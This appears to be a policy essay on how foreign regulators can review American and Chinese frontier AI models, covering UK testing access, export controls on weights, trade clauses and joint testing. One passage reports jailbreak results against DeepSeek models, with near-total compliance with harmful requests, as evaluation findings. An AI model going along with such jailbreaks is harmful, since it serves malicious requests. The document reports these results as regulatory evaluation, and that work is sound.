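Britain's AISI had much better access than the EU. It had tested Mythos Preview, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said at the launch that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

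Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An official quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment, but it probably withheld Mythos 5.1 at least partly because of this request.

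The security argument has some merit. HSF Kramer cite a news report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems, and a government would reasonably want to fix them before anyone else could look for them. But the American framework allows reviews of up to 30 days. If a company releases its model on day 31, a British review that has to wait for the American one to finish cannot begin before release. Semafor reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer.

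The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Britain regained its access within weeks without any legal power to demand it, but Washington could make the same request again.

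### What American export law covers

American export rules apply to information as well as goods. If a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rules may therefore still apply when a foreign regulator inspects weights at a company's offices in San Francisco.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. The rule would still have allowed most transfers to organisations based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain but not Greece, where ENISA has its headquarters. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

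That seems to have left no general licence requirement that would stop a company from sending weights to a close ally. But Commerce can impose one on a single company at any time by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. The June order was such a letter.

The order went further than earlier controls because it covered people who only send queries to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

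Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also argues that a reply from Fable 5 probably doesn't release the technology behind it, although access to the weights probably does. Commerce could respond that foreigners can train a rival model on the replies. But the essay points out that the rules exempt compiled software from the provision on foreign nationals, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

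Black-box access is therefore the legally safest option for a foreign reviewer. An interface that returns activations is harder to classify, and a copy of the weights is the most likely to need a licence. An authority that wants deeper access should have the company ask Commerce for a written ruling before the review starts.

Secrecy laws are a separate obstacle. According to RUSI, the American government uses a classified threshold to decide which models to preview, so an ally may not know why it examined one model and not another. Nuclear weapon design information is secret under American law from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model's answers in a test of its nuclear weapons knowledge could therefore be too secret to show to a foreign reviewer. A 1958 defence agreement lets the United States share some of this information with Britain, but the European Commission has no comparable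 arrangement.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) does this, and also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it lets a regulator require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian authority checking one American model could probably rely on that exemption. The exemption would be less likely to cover a rule that made every developer file its code before selling anything.

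The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, has a similar ban in Article 14.17 but no equally clear exemption for regulators. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Governments can also require changes to code to make it comply with their laws. A regulator that wanted to read a popular chatbot's code might have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting human life and health.

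Neither clause blocks the Commission from examining an American model, because the EU is not a party to either agreement. The CPTPP also does not protect American companies in Britain, because the United States is not a member.

Both clauses also leave it unclear whether they cover weights. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so they are probably neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. If so, these clauses protect the relatively ordinary software around a model but not the model itself.

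### What a regulator can threaten

A market regulator can fine a company, restrict its product or remove it from sale. These powers are much less useful when the company's own government has forbidden access. A wilful breach of American export controls can bring a fine of $1 million for each violation and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. An executive who had to choose between those penalties and a European fine on the company would probably obey American law. The European Commission would then have to negotiate with the American government.

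Threats work better when the company itself is refusing. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and controls.

For years, China did not let American inspectors properly examine the auditors of Chinese companies whose shares traded in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in those shares if the obstruction continued for three years. The two countries reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. They chose eight audits to examine and found serious deficiencies in seven. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

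AI companies can also leave. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europe would lose more if several leading AI developers left than New York lost from five share listings, so companies may not believe a threat to ban their models. An authority could make a smaller threat, such as keeping a model out of hospitals and power grids until reviewers have examined it.

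The Commission has some leverage over Mythos 5, even though Anthropic sells it to only a few customers. Because Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission could order an examination of that model without its safeguards and learn much of what it wanted to know about Mythos 5.

### Chinese models under American and European review

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a foreign reviewer can download and test them without anyone's permission. The reviewer can also fine-tune them and examine their activations without the developer being able to watch. In this respect, an American official can examine one of these models more thoroughly than a British official can examine Claude, whose weights are not public.

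CAISI published such a review of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The Commerce Department used the results to promote American AI, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can check the DeepSeek figure by downloading the weights and repeating the test. According to Transformer, researchers at FAR.AI later found three jailbreaks that made DeepSeek's V4-Pro comply with nearly all harmful requests.

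Published weights can therefore be enough to refute a claim about capability or refusal training. They do not include the training corpus, earlier checkpoints or staff memos discussing the risks. Reviewers also cannot tell from the weights how the company uses more advanced models internally, or whether its hosted service runs the same version.

Chinese law makes those records hard to obtain. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company might cite this article to refuse a request from the Commission. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and what it used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company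 to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still download the weights.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it who keeps a copy of the technical documentation, so the AI Office can request it from someone in its jurisdiction. However, developers of open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, and the documentation describes the training data without including it.

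### Reviewing a model without moving it

| Arrangement | What it requires | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Examination in the home country | Visas, security clearance and possibly an export licence | The host must trust the visitors with what they learn; the visitors must trust machines and records that they do not control |
| Mutual recognition | Comparable standards, and checks on each other's reviewers | Each authority must trust the other's competence and its independence from its own industry |
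| Joint testing | Access for both authorities at the same time | Each must trust the other with its test methods and early findings |
| Shared results without shared weights | Agreed tests, full records and a way to confirm which model ran | The authority receiving the results must trust whoever ran the tests, or the hardware that signed them |

Examination in the home country works well for documents and interviews. The Hong Kong inspections are a good precedent because the visiting inspectors chose what to examine. Examination there would do less to satisfy a government that objects to foreigners learning how a model works.

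Mutual recognition would save the most work but takes years to establish. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They updated the agreement in 2017, but it did not take full effect until American officials finished assessing every EU country's inspectorate in 2019.

A regulator can also abruptly stop relying on a foreign regulator's review. European regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, they insisted on their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA.

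Governments are more willing to accept each other's basic checks than deeper ones. About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have generally recognised certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless they have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. AI authorities could start by accepting each other's results on simple black-box tests. They do not yet have a common standard even for those, and Britain cannot judge whether an American review is equivalent to its own while the terms remain secret.

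Joint testing has already worked for frontier models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports. Testing in parallel also removes the delay that threatened Britain's access in September 2026. It would not fully satisfy the US government's wish to secure its own systems first. To help with that, the companies could give both governments a version with its most dangerous cyber abilities blocked, then unblock them for Britain after an agreed number of days.

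If a government will not allow even that, foreign reviewers could send their tests to the home authority, which would run them and return the results. The reviewers should ask for full transcripts as well as scores. They could also include tasks they know the model can do, and treat a poor result on those as a sign that something went wrong. This would catch carelessness more reliably than deception, because an authority that recognised these tasks could run them properly and neglect the rest.

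A secure enclave would reduce the need to trust the home authority, and Singapore's institute has already used one to run secret tests on a Google model. But the reviewer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is probably subject to American law. Britain or Singapore may accept that, but China would have good reason to refuse. The home government would also need to agree in advance which results can leave the country, because otherwise it could classify the most alarming ones after seeing them.
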